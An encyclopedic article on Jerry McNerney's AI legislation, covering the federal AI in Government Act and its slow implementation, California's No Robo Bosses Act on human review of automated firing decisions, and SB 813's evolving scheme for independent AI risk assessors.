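# Jerry McNerney's AI legislation in Congress and the California Senate

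## McNerney's background and his AI work in Congress

Jerry McNerney, an American politician and a mathematician by training, has written laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in both the US Congress and the California State Senate. His federal measure, the AI in Government Act of 2020, concerns how federal agencies buy and use AI. Two of his state bills became law in September 2026. Under SB 813, California designates independent organizations to assess the risks of AI. SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", requires human oversight when employers use AI to discipline or fire workers.

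McNerney, a Democrat born in 1951, earned his doctorate in mathematics at the University of New Mexico in 1981. He worked on national security programs for several years as a contractor to Sandia National Laboratories, a federal research center, and in 1985 took a senior engineering job at U.S. Windpower. He later advised utilities on energy and ran a start-up that made wind turbines. He served in the US House of Representatives from January 2007 to January 2023. In November 2024 he won a seat in the California Senate, where he represents San Joaquin County and part of Alameda County.

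### The Congressional AI Caucus

A congressional caucus is a voluntary group of members who share an interest. Its members can hold briefings, bring in experts and look for colleagues to cosponsor a bill, but unlike a committee, a caucus cannot amend a bill, send one to the floor or compel a witness to testify.

McNerney led the AI caucus for four years, but John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, founded it. The Congressional AI Caucus' announcement, *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, dates the first founding to 2015 and presents the 2017 caucus, with the Texas Republican Pete Olson as co-chair, as a new launch. Nextgov's *Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction* (2017) credited both men with founding it in May 2017. The two dates probably differ because caucuses register again with each new Congress. Delaney's announcement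 lists five other members, not including McNerney.

On December 13, 2018, Olson announced that McNerney would replace Delaney as the group's co-chair. Delaney was stepping down to focus on a presidential campaign (Axios, 2018). After Olson left the House in January 2021, McNerney shared the post with Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican.

The caucus focused mostly on education. Olson gave its motto as "Educate then Legislate" in his farewell to his first co-chair, which the Congressional AI Caucus published as *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*. In September 2019 the caucus had 24 members, and its two co-chairs said at a Politico event that they were still mainly trying to inform their colleagues, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. Under McNerney and Gonzalez, the caucus added AI Across America, a series of forums with the nonprofit SeedAI on spreading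 AI education, training and research beyond the places that already had them.

Its leaders also wrote bills. Delaney and Olson sponsored the FUTURE of AI Act in December 2017, a year before McNerney became co-chair. The bill, announced in the Office of Sen. Maria Cantwell's *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017), would have set up a federal advisory committee on AI, but it did not pass. McNerney's own bill went further by giving agencies work to do.

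### The AI in Government Act

In 2019, federal departments were taking up AI separately and without common rules. The Pentagon had opened its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center the year before, and other departments had their own projects. Federal Times' *Congress thinks departments need to coordinate on AI efforts* (2019) reports that Olson and McNerney complained of the poor coordination at a conference that December. President Trump had issued an executive order on AI in February 2019, but it dealt with research, training and technical standards. Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, told the House that the order had not established "the necessary accountability or governing policies" for agencies that used AI tools.

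McNerney introduced H.R. 2575 with Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, on May 8, 2019 (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 2575*, 2020). The version the House eventually passed, printed in full in the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), has three operative parts.

One part of the Act created an AI Center of Excellence inside the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that handles much of the government's purchasing and property. The center was to bring together people from agencies, industry and universities, publish information on AI projects across the government, and advise agencies on buying and using AI. It had no power to approve or stop a project. The section that created it was to expire five years after enactment.

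Another part dealt with rules. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the executive branch for the president, had to send every agency a memorandum on AI. The memorandum was to cover four matters:

- how agencies should make policy on acquiring and using AI, and which officials would be responsible
- how to remove barriers to its use "while protecting civil liberties, civil rights, and economic and national security"
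- how to find and reduce discriminatory effects, including those that come from training data
- what an agency's own plan should contain

Each agency then had 180 days to publish either a plan for following the memorandum or a written statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to. OMB had to revise the memorandum every two years for ten years.

The last part, on staff, required the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, to identify the skills that AI jobs need, estimate how many federal employees held such jobs, and forecast the need two and five years ahead. OPM also had to create or update an "occupational series" for AI, the official category the government uses to classify, grade and advertise a job. Without one, an agency may struggle to recruit for AI work or count the people who do it.

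In his floor speech, McNerney said that agencies' plans "must address privacy and civil liberties considerations". The Act required this less directly, by making each agency's plan match the OMB memorandum, which had to recommend ways of using AI that protected those rights. OMB, under whichever president was in office, would therefore decide how strict the protections were. The Act set no penalty for a missed deadline.

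The House passed the bill by voice vote on September 14, 2020, under suspension of the rules, a fast procedure for widely supported measures that limits debate to forty minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate placed it on its calendar the next day and took no further action, according to LegiScan's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020). McNerney and Olson were still arguing for it on October 23, MeriTalk (2020) reported. Congress then put the text into the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, a large year-end spending package that became law on December 27, 2020. H.R. 2575 itself never became law, but the enacted version, which appears in a note in the U.S. Code's *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, has the same duties and deadlines as the House bill. McNerney had credited Senators Rob Portman, Kamala Harris and Cory Gardner with leading the effort in the Senate.

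### What the agencies did under the Act

Three years later, most of the central duties were overdue. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that GSA had set up its center, but OMB had not issued the memorandum and OPM had not produced the occupational series. The table lists the deadlines, counted from the day of enactment, and what happened.

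| Agency | Duty | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA | AI Center of Excellence | No date | In place by December 2023; section due to lapse December 2025 |
| OMB | Memorandum on acquiring and using AI | September 2021 | March 2024, with a replacement in April 2025 |
| Each agency | Plan, or statement that it uses no AI | 180 days after the memorandum | Delayed until OMB acted |
| OPM | List of key AI skills | Mid-2022 | July 2023 |
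| OPM | Workforce estimate and forecasts | Mid-2022 | Complete by April 2024 |
| OPM | New or updated occupational series | Mid-2022 | Still missing in May 2024, according to GAO |

OMB's delay did the most damage because agencies could not write plans to follow guidance that did not exist. OMB issued the memorandum in March 2024, two and a half years late and five months after President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave it new deadlines for AI guidance. The timing suggests that the order prompted OMB to act when the statute alone had not. GAO still judged the requirement only partly met because OMB had not supplied the template for agency plans.

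President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the AI in Government Act still required OMB to have a memorandum in force. OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), replaced the Biden memorandum with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, citing the Act as the law that required it. He told agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and adopt AI faster. He also kept minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people, and told agencies to stop using such a system if they could not control its risks. The memorandum does not cover national security systems. OMB must next update the memorandum by April 3, 2027, and the updates continue until 2037, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

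OPM resisted the occupational series because it did not think one category could hold everyone who works on AI in government, including data scientists, mathematicians, software engineers and IT specialists. It told Nextgov/FCW that it would instead issue guidance covering several kinds of job (*OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue*, 2024). Veronica Hinton, an OPM associate director, issued *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* in April 2024. It let agencies add "Artificial Intelligence" in parentheses to an existing job title when the employee did AI work most of the time. Hinton wrote that this met the requirements of the Act.

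GAO disagreed, noting in May 2024 that OPM had finished the estimate and the forecasts but had neither created nor updated a series. GAO's reading of the Act is better, because OPM's argument is only a reason not to create a single new category, and the Act also allowed it to revise existing ones. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, was more worried about the lost time. In remarks that Stanford Law School republished, he criticized the "puzzling delays and lack of transparency" at OPM and warned that without a forecast and a series, the White House's planned AI "talent surge" could turn into a "talent blip".

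Congress built on the Act in December 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act, which requires OMB to make sure that federal AI contracts follow the memorandum, so the memorandum's terms now affect the companies that sell AI to the government as well as the agencies that use it.

### Other bills and statements in the House

McNerney also wrote the AI for Consumer Product Safety Act (H.R. 8128). It would have required the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates the safety of household goods, to run a pilot program using AI for tasks such as tracking injuries or spotting recalled products still on sale. The House passed it in September 2020 as part of a package called the Consumer Safety Technology Act and passed a second version (H.R. 3723) in June 2021. The Senate passed neither version.

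In public, McNerney mainly argued that the country needed more AI. MeriTalk reported that at a Politico event in July 2019, he said AI could do "tremendous public good" in areas such as medical diagnosis, precision farming and managing the flow of energy, but also warned that it would eliminate jobs. That December, he said the government was not spending enough on AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Lawmakers Call for Increased AI Collaboration Between Agencies*.

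His federal legislation fits those remarks. Its main aim was to get agencies to use AI, and colleagues supported it on that ground, with Cloud citing a Deloitte estimate that automation could save the government up to $41 billion a year. It also set limits, but these applied only to the government's own systems and depended on how strictly OMB wrote its guidance. The AI in Government Act did not give people harmed by an agency's AI a right to sue, or tell private companies how to build AI or use it on their own workers. McNerney took up the treatment of workers only after he joined the California Senate.

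### How a California bill becomes law

California's legislature has a 40-member Senate and an 80-member Assembly and works in two-year sessions. The legislator who carries a bill is its author. The sponsor is the outside group, such as a labor federation, that proposed the bill or backs it. In Congress, "sponsor" means the legislator. Bills that start in the Senate have numbers beginning with SB.

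A new bill goes first to one or more committees in the author's house. Before each hearing, committee staff publish an analysis that sets out existing law, the change the bill would make, and the groups for and against it. These analyses are often the best public record of why a bill changed. Authors accept amendments to win votes or quiet opponents, and they may replace the whole text, so the final bill can have little in common with the original. A bill that stalls in the first year of a session can often resume in the second.

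An ordinary bill needs 21 votes to pass the Senate and 41 to pass the Assembly. If the second house amends it, the bill returns to the first house for a concurrence vote, in which members can accept or reject the changes but cannot add their own.

The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature. He normally has 12 days to decide, but he has about a month for the many bills that pass in the last weeks of the legislative year, so signings and vetoes cluster in September and October. When he vetoes a bill, he sends a message giving his reasons. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it has not done so for more than forty years. An author who still wants the law usually rewrites the bill to meet the governor's objections and introduces it again under a new number.

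## The No Robo Bosses Act, from the 2025 veto to the 2026 law

McNerney introduced the first "No Robo Bosses Act", a workplace bill numbered SB 7, in December 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. McNerney introduced a rewritten version, SB 947, in February 2026. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and employers must comply from July 1, 2027. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored both bills.

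Both bills regulate automated decision systems (ADS), a term McNerney took from a 2024 state law, AB 2885. An ADS is software that uses AI, machine learning, statistics or data analysis to produce a simple result, such as a score, classification or recommendation. The result must assist or replace human judgment and materially affect people. The definition excludes spam filters, firewalls, antivirus software, calculators, databases and "identity and access management tools", which control who can log in or open a door. It is still broad, because it covers software that doesn't use machine learning. For example, a statistical formula that ranks cashiers by speed could qualify.

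### SB 7 as it reached the governor

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), applied to private and public employers and protected independent contractors as well as employees. It covered many "employment-related decisions", including pay, schedules, promotions and the assignment of tasks. An employer that used an ADS for any of these decisions, apart from hiring, had to give the affected workers written notice at least 30 days before first using it. The notice had to describe the kinds of decision involved, the data the system would collect, who created the system and any quota it set or measured. Employers also had to keep a current list of every ADS they used, and to tell job applicants if one would be used in hiring.

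Stricter rules applied to firing, discipline and "deactivation", in which an app-based company cuts a driver or courier off from its platform. An employer could not rely solely on an ADS for these decisions. If it relied primarily on one, a human reviewer had to examine the output and gather other relevant information, "if any", such as personnel files or witness interviews. The worker then received a written notice and could ask once a year for a copy of the last 12 months of their own data that the system had mainly used.

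The bill also barred employers from using an ADS to infer protected traits such as race or disability, to act against workers for exercising their legal rights, or to make employment decisions based mainly on customer ratings. The Labor Commissioner, who enforces California's wage and workplace laws, or public prosecutors would enforce the bill. The penalty was $500.

McNerney had already made major concessions by then. The final version omitted workers' right to appeal an automated decision, which had been in the March 2025 version. The Assembly Appropriations Committee had also removed a general ban on using an ADS to predict workers' behavior. The Assembly passed the amended bill 45 to 17 on September 11, 2025, and the Senate agreed to it 27 to 10 the next day.

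### The arguments of labor and business

Supporters and opponents made much the same arguments about both bills. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) reprints long passages from their letters. The union federation cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a résumé website, in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions about workers such as raises and layoffs. A fifth of those managers, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let AI make the final decision with no human input. A commercial survey is weak evidence of how often employers let software decide whom to fire.

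The committee's analysis retells a 2018 BBC story about a software developer named Diallo, whose entry pass stopped working. His original manager had been laid off and had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. The system treated Diallo as dismissed and shut off his access, and he was escorted out of the building. His current manager could do nothing. The company took three weeks to find the cause, and Diallo lost three weeks' pay.

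The federation also said that Amazon Flex, an app independent contractors use to deliver parcels, penalizes drivers for delays they cannot control, such as a traffic jam or a locked gate, and may then cut them off automatically with little chance of appeal. McNerney also raised fairness, citing a 2024 national survey, reported in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), in which 63% of Black workers and 52% of Latino workers said they worked under automated management, compared with 35% of white workers.

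The California Chamber of Commerce led a large coalition of employers against both bills. The coalition said it understood the concern about people losing their jobs solely because of an automated tool, but argued that McNerney's rules went far beyond that and would bring high compliance costs and lawsuits, even for the smallest firms. It defended banks' use of fraud-prediction software, which can also catch dishonest staff, and the use of customer feedback, which may be the best evidence of performance where no supervisor is present. The coalition also warned that the rules would discourage tools that could reduce human bias.

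Local governments objected that nobody had shown them examples of public employers misusing these systems, and that union contracts already let their staff appeal. Uber and Lyft pointed to Proposition 22, the ballot measure that makes their drivers independent contractors. It already requires an appeals process for deactivations, and a 2025 law, AB 1340, also lets drivers bargain over them.

### Newsom's veto

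Newsom gave three reasons for the veto in his message of October 13, 2025, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025). He began by accepting that unregulated use of an ADS can harm workers in some cases.

His first objection was that SB 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He was right about the notices, which the bill required regardless of how risky a system was. Even a program that only drew up weekly shifts would have triggered one. He was less fair in saying that the bill failed to address misuse directly, because it prohibited several specific misuses.

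He then called the limits on employers too broad. For example, he said, a ban on using customer ratings as the main input would take away a way of rewarding good employees. He read the clause accurately, since it covered pay and promotion as well as punishment. McNerney could have met the objection by limiting the clause to firing and discipline.

The third reason was that other rules already covered some of what the bill addressed. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, had finalized regulations on automated decisions that September. The privacy law itself has protected workers and job applicants since 2023. The regulations apply when a business uses technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in decisions such as hiring or firing. The business must tell people beforehand, explain the system's logic on request and, with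 exceptions, let them opt out.

These rules overlap with SB 7, which required businesses covered by the privacy law to keep following them. But they apply mainly to larger private companies, leaving out public employers and many small ones, and they do not prohibit a company from firing someone based solely on a machine's output. A second set of rules, from California's civil-rights regulators, took effect in October 2025. It confirms that the state's ban on job discrimination applies to decisions made with an ADS and requires employers to keep the records for four years. These rules help workers harmed by a biased system, but not workers fired because of a system's mistake.

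Newsom wanted to see how well the privacy regulations worked before he signed a new law. The legislature did not override him.

### From SB 7 to SB 947

Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, presents the new bill as a response to the governor's concerns. At first, the bill addressed only some of them. The March 2026 version did not require advance notices or regulate hiring, but it kept the limit on customer ratings that Newsom had singled out, and it was stricter than SB 7 in several ways. The Chamber's coalition complained that McNerney had undone amendments he had already accepted. The table compares the three texts.

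| Subject | SB 7, September 2025 | SB 947, March 2026 | SB 947 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Notice before use | 30 days | None | None |
| Job applicants | Employer must tell them | No rule | No rule |
| When a human must review a firing | Employer relies "primarily" on the ADS | ADS assists at all | Employer relies "primarily" on the ADS |
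| The reviewer's task | Review the output and any other relevant information | Independent investigation | Corroborate the decision with the system's own data or other information |
| Output that the employer cannot corroborate | No rule | Employer may not use it | Employer may not use it |
| Predicting behavior | Ban limited to workers' use of their legal rights | General ban | Ban limited to workers' use of their legal rights |
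| Customer ratings as main input | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| What the worker can request | Copy of 12 months of data | The same, plus the output, the supporting evidence and the vendor's name | Description of the data |
| Worker's own lawsuit | No | Yes | No |
| Penalty | $500 | $500 | $500 per violation |

McNerney gave up the stricter parts in stages. On June 4 he returned to the "primarily" test and narrowed the ban on predicting behavior to predictions that an employer meant to use in an employment decision. That version still let workers sue, but by June 16 he had removed that right, along with the limit on customer ratings and a clause against setting pay from an individual's personal data. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) called the result "significantly narrower" than SB 7, although the bill still covered contractors and required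 an independent investigation.

Both were removed before the final vote. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* still listed the independent investigation requirement after the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 30, so McNerney probably dropped it on August 21, the date LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) gives for the last amendments. The Assembly passed the bill 53 to 14 on August 30, and the Senate accepted the changes 28 to 10 the next day.

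Almost everything he removed was on the list of objections that the Chamber's coalition had sent to the Senate in April. The coalition still opposed the bill. On the day of the signing, Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that the Chamber had opposed it over compliance costs and possible penalties.

McNerney did gain one provision late in the process. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, requires an employer shown to have used an ADS in a disciplinary decision to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This matters because the employer holds nearly all the evidence about how it reached a decision. None of the committee analyses through June 23 lists the clause.

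Part of the lost ban on prediction also survived in another law. The March version had covered software that infers a worker's emotional state, and on the day he signed SB 947, Newsom also signed AB 1883, which restricts AI surveillance that infers emotions. He had asked for time to assess the privacy regulations, but he signed SB 947 before anyone could judge their results. Businesses already using automated tools had until January 1, 2027, to comply with those regulations.

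### An example: a firing based on a productivity score

Suppose a warehouse uses software that logs each employee's scans and pauses and turns them into a weekly productivity score. In August 2027, one employee's score falls below the cut-off, and the company decides to fire her mainly for that reason.

The software is an ADS because it issues a score that assists a decision about her job. The company may not act on the score alone. It must direct a person to corroborate the decision, using the data behind the score or other information such as her supervisor's evaluations, her personnel file or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer finds that half of her "idle" time came from a broken conveyor belt, the score is misleading and the company may not use it, though it could still dismiss her on other grounds.

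If the reviewer supports the decision, the company must give her a separate written notice when it tells her that she has lost her job. The notice has to be in plain language and contain four things:

- that the company relied primarily on an ADS
- that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output
- whom she can contact about the decision and her right to a description of her data
- that the company may not retaliate against her for using her rights

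She can then ask for "a meaningful, objective description" of her own data. The act gives her no right to the data itself, the formula behind the score or the reviewer's evidence. It also sets no deadline for the company's answer and gives her no right to appeal. A separate California law on warehouse quotas, AB 701 of 2021, still protects her if the company set a pace that left no time for breaks or using the bathroom.

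If she thinks the company broke the rules, she can complain to the Labor Commissioner, who may investigate, order temporary relief, issue a citation or go to court. A public prosecutor may also bring a case. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so a company that skipped both the review and the notice might owe $1,000, although the act does not specify how to count violations. A court case could cost the company much more, because the commissioner or prosecutor can also seek punitive damages and attorney's fees. The act does not apply if her union contract expressly waives it and provides its own protection from algorithmic management.

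### Weak points in the enacted law

The employee's rights depend on the word "primarily", which the act does not define. An employer that decides a score was only one factor among several owes the employee no review, no notice and no description of her data. She may then never learn that an ADS played a part. The 30-day notice in SB 7 would have informed her in advance, but McNerney dropped it to satisfy Newsom. Dropping it also weakens the rule on proof, which helps only after someone has shown that the employer used an ADS.

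That rule has a drafting problem too. It applies once an ADS "was used to make a disciplinary or deactivation decision", which leaves out termination. "Deactivation" looks like a leftover from the versions that covered app-based contractors. A court would probably apply the clause to firings, because the same sentence later mentions a "termination decision", but an employer could argue otherwise.

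The review may be weak. Because the reviewer can corroborate a score with "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output", a manager could check the warehouse employee's score against the same scanner logs that generated it. This would catch a mistake in the calculation, but if the scanner had failed to record her work, the score would match the logs even though both were wrong. SB 7 at least required the reviewer to look for other information. The act also sets no standard for the reviewer's training or independence, or for how long a review should take.

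SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an essay published in November, illustrates this criticism with an example from Amazon. In 2018 a lawyer for the company told federal labor officials that its system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over productivity at a Baltimore warehouse. Amazon said supervisors could override the system. The essay argues that California has written that arrangement into law. This is a little harsh. Amazon described a power that supervisors might never use, while SB 947 requires someone to review each case and forbids employers to use a score that the review does not support. How much these requirements add will depend on how seriously employers take the review.

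Larger companies may have a reason to do more than SB 947 requires. The privacy agency's regulations count a human as involved in a decision only if that person understands the system's output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. A company whose reviewer merely confirms the score could satisfy SB 947 and still fall under the privacy rules.

Several cases that supporters cited for the bill now fall outside it. Amazon Flex drivers are independent contractors. Diallo was working under a contract, and the system that locked him out may be an access tool that the definition excludes. But the act defines "employ" broadly, as "to engage, suffer, or permit to work", so people whom a company has wrongly labeled as contractors may still qualify.

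Enforcement is also in doubt. SB 7 would have required the Labor Commissioner to enforce it ("shall"), while SB 947 only permits this ("may"). The commissioner's department had not estimated the cost of SB 947, but the Senate Appropriations Committee expected at least millions of dollars a year, based on similar laws. Workers cannot sue under the act if the commissioner is slow, because it gives them no private right of action, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). Lawyers may try California's Private Attorneys General Act instead, which lets employees sue on the state's behalf for many Labor Code penalties. SB 947 does not mention that law.

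Supporters have defended the law's main principle. Lorena Gonzalez, the union federation's president, said before the signing that "we cannot have workplaces where humans are fired by AI", and the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory afterward. Lawyers for employers have focused on the extra work, and CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) told clients to expect significant new duties on top of the existing regulations.

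Some advice to employers already differs from the law's text on what those duties are. Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), a consultancy's note from October, says that the reviewer must use information from outside the system. The final law does not require this, though it would be the safer practice and is close to what McNerney proposed in March.

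## SB 813 and the independent assessment of AI systems

SB 813 covers all kinds of AI, not only the software that employers use. Under McNerney's first version, from March 2025, certification by a private safety body would have protected AI companies from most lawsuits over injuries their products caused. The law Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, directs a state agency to decide what makes an organization expert enough to assess the risks of AI. It grants no immunity and doesn't require anyone to undergo a review.

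### The March 2025 design

McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025 as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. He replaced the whole text on March 26, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the bill's versions and analyses. The new text would have created "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), private bodies with the power to certify AI. The scheme had four steps:

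1. A private body applied to the state attorney general with a plan. The plan had to explain how it would audit developers, how it would handle dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI models acting autonomously, and when an updated model would need a new certificate.
2. The attorney general judged the applicant's staff, methods and independence from the AI industry, and designated it as an MRO for three years. He had to designate at least one MRO and could not change an applicant's plan.
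3. The MRO certified AI models and applications that met its standards, and withdrew the certificate from any that stopped meeting them.
4. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, a defendant could use the certificate as an affirmative defense, a fact that defeats a claim even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. The only exception was intentional misconduct.

The attorney general could revoke a designation if, for example, the MRO lost its independence or a product it had certified caused significant harm.

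### Private regulators under public supervision

Before SB 813, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, proposed licensing private regulators for AI in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government sets the results it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. Competition should lead the regulators to find better and cheaper methods, while the threat of losing a license should stop them from becoming lax.

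*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by policy analyst Dean Ball, proposed a voluntary version of the scheme. Developers who joined would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI models. McNerney's bill offered a similar bargain, but its protection was much wider because it also covered harm caused by a developer's own carelessness.

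Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of governance, sponsored SB 813. It wanted expert bodies, not agencies or legislators, to write safety standards and keep them up to date. A group of academics and other AI experts also supported the bill, arguing that AI changes too quickly for traditional agencies to regulate well. In the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), Fathom compared its model to financial reporting, where a private board writes the accounting standards. The comparison is imperfect because public companies must follow those standards and can still be sued when they do.

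### Objections to the liability shield

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), written by legislative staff for a hearing on April 29, contains the most detailed criticism of the bill. The staff called independent evaluation "a strong policy aim" but criticized the immunity. Californians normally have to pay for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, which gives companies a reason to look for dangers and fix them. With immunity, a certified developer would have had little reason to do more than keep its certificate. A company using a certified product would even have had a reason not to examine it, because knowing about a fault might help prove intentional misconduct.

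SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener that Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of the most powerful models to take precautions against critical harms. The staff wrote that SB 1047 would have set a minimum level of care, while SB 813 set a maximum.

Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the shield was unnecessary because a careful developer could already tell a court that it had followed an MRO's standards, and the court could decide whether those standards were good enough. Three civil-society groups gave the example of an armed AI drone that accidentally shoots down a passenger plane, and argued that its developer would owe the victims nothing if the drone's AI had a certificate.

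MROs would also have competed for clients, which would have given them a reason to offer easy standards. An MRO would have audited its own independence, and the worst penalty it faced for doing its job badly was losing its designation. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that only a handful of organizations were likely to qualify as MROs and that it was one of them. It stood to gain from the bill, which required the attorney general to approve at least one applicant, though it may also have sincerely believed in the system.

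Industry groups also opposed the bill, despite the immunity. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "significant harm" were unclear, and that the attorney general's office lacked the technical expertise to choose MROs. TechNet, a technology trade group, feared that the independence rules would exclude people who knew how AI products are built. It preferred established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

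According to the bill's preamble, the shield would encourage investment and careful development by lowering the risk of lawsuits. That reasoning depended on strict standards, which the bill left to the MROs. The critics had the better argument, at least about a shield this broad.

### One lawsuit under three rules

The Judiciary Committee's staff illustrated the problem with a hypothetical example involving self-driving cars. A developer gets its driving software certified and sells it to a fleet company. The company notices serious safety problems but sends the cars onto public streets anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family sues both companies for negligence.

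At the April hearing, McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption, which a court takes as true until evidence shows otherwise. The enacted law has a third rule. The table applies all three rules to the family's case, assuming for the third that the software had been audited.

| Rule | The developer | The fleet company |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative defense (March 2025) | Wins if it proves that the software was certified when the pedestrian died | Wins on the same ground, although it knew of the problems |
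| Rebuttable presumption (May 2025) | The court presumes that it took reasonable care until the family produces evidence to the contrary | No protection |
| Enacted law (2026) | The audit counts as evidence but does not decide the case | The same |

The change in May 2025 removed most of the protection from liability. A family suing for negligence already has to prove that the developer was careless, so a presumption that can be rebutted with evidence gives the developer little extra protection. The fleet company lost all its protection because the presumption covered only developers.

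Under the enacted law, the developer can show the jury that it had an audit, and the family can reply that the audit was superficial or missed the fault. The fleet company can do the same, but what it knew about the cars would probably matter far more. This is close to what Consumer Attorneys said courts could do without any new law.

### From MROs to a state commission

The Judiciary Committee passed the amended bill 10 to 0. It then went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which places costly bills on a "suspense file" and decides on them together. The committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) warned of potentially significant costs for the attorney general's department and the courts. The committee held the bill on May 23, which stopped it for the year.

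While SB 813 was stalled, other events strengthened the case for independent assessment. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a panel of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, for advice on regulating advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the panel's final report, was published in June 2025. It supported third-party evaluation and recommended legal protection for researchers who test AI models in good faith. In September, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Wiener had dropped a requirement for annual outside audits before the bill passed.

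McNerney revived SB 813 on January 5, 2026, without any liability protection. The committee analyses do not explain why he removed it, but he probably did so because it had drawn the strongest objections and accounted for the expected court costs. Consumer Attorneys and the three civil-society groups were no longer registered opponents by July, which fits this explanation.

The January version renamed the private bodies "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). A new California AI Standards and Safety Commission, made up mostly of the governor's appointees, would replace the attorney general in choosing them. Its members could not work for AI companies or own shares in them. IVOs would still write their own standards and certify products, but a certificate would no longer have any legal effect. TechNet, which had opposed the version with the shield, complained that the new one "lacks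 clear incentives". The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7 on January 27.

### The partnership with AB 1405

In June 2026 McNerney rewrote the bill again to fit with AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee. AB 1405 would set up a registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 would supply the standards for their work. SB 813 would take effect only if AB 1405 also became law.

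This version departed from Fathom's original idea by having the commission write the standards, which would have two levels. "Minimum compliance standards" would test whether an AI system met state law, and "advanced safety standards" would test whether it went well beyond that. Ordinary auditors could apply the minimum standards, while the advanced ones were meant for IVOs, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) called "effectively super-auditors".

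The committee's staff gave a good reason for starting with the auditors. California legislators had repeatedly proposed compulsory AI audits, but none of the proposals had become law. Besides SB 53, the staff listed a bill on AI in health care and one on companion chatbots that had lost their audit requirements during the legislative process. The Chamber and other trade groups had objected that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent", with no agreed procedures or rules of conduct. If a lack of qualified auditors was blocking a mandate, the state could remove that obstacle by deciding who was qualified.

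The Chamber objected to this solution too, arguing that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to judge AI in fields as different as health care, finance and transportation, and that California should rely on national and international standards. TechNet pointed to separate proposals in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that companies would face conflicting rules.

At the July 1 hearing, McNerney accepted several amendments. They gave the Assembly speaker and the Senate Rules Committee one appointment each to the commission, as the advocacy group Encode had asked. They also added the clause making an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

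### The end of the commission

The commission stayed in the bill until August 24, when McNerney removed it and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's technology and purchasing departments. Again, the record gives no reason, but two problems had come up that month. Assembly analysts said the commission would cost the state an unknown amount, "likely totaling tens of millions of dollars". The California Department of Technology also objected that the commission would overlap with its own duties under SB 53 and might produce competing recommendations. McNerney's amendment saved most of the money and moved the work to the department's parent agency.

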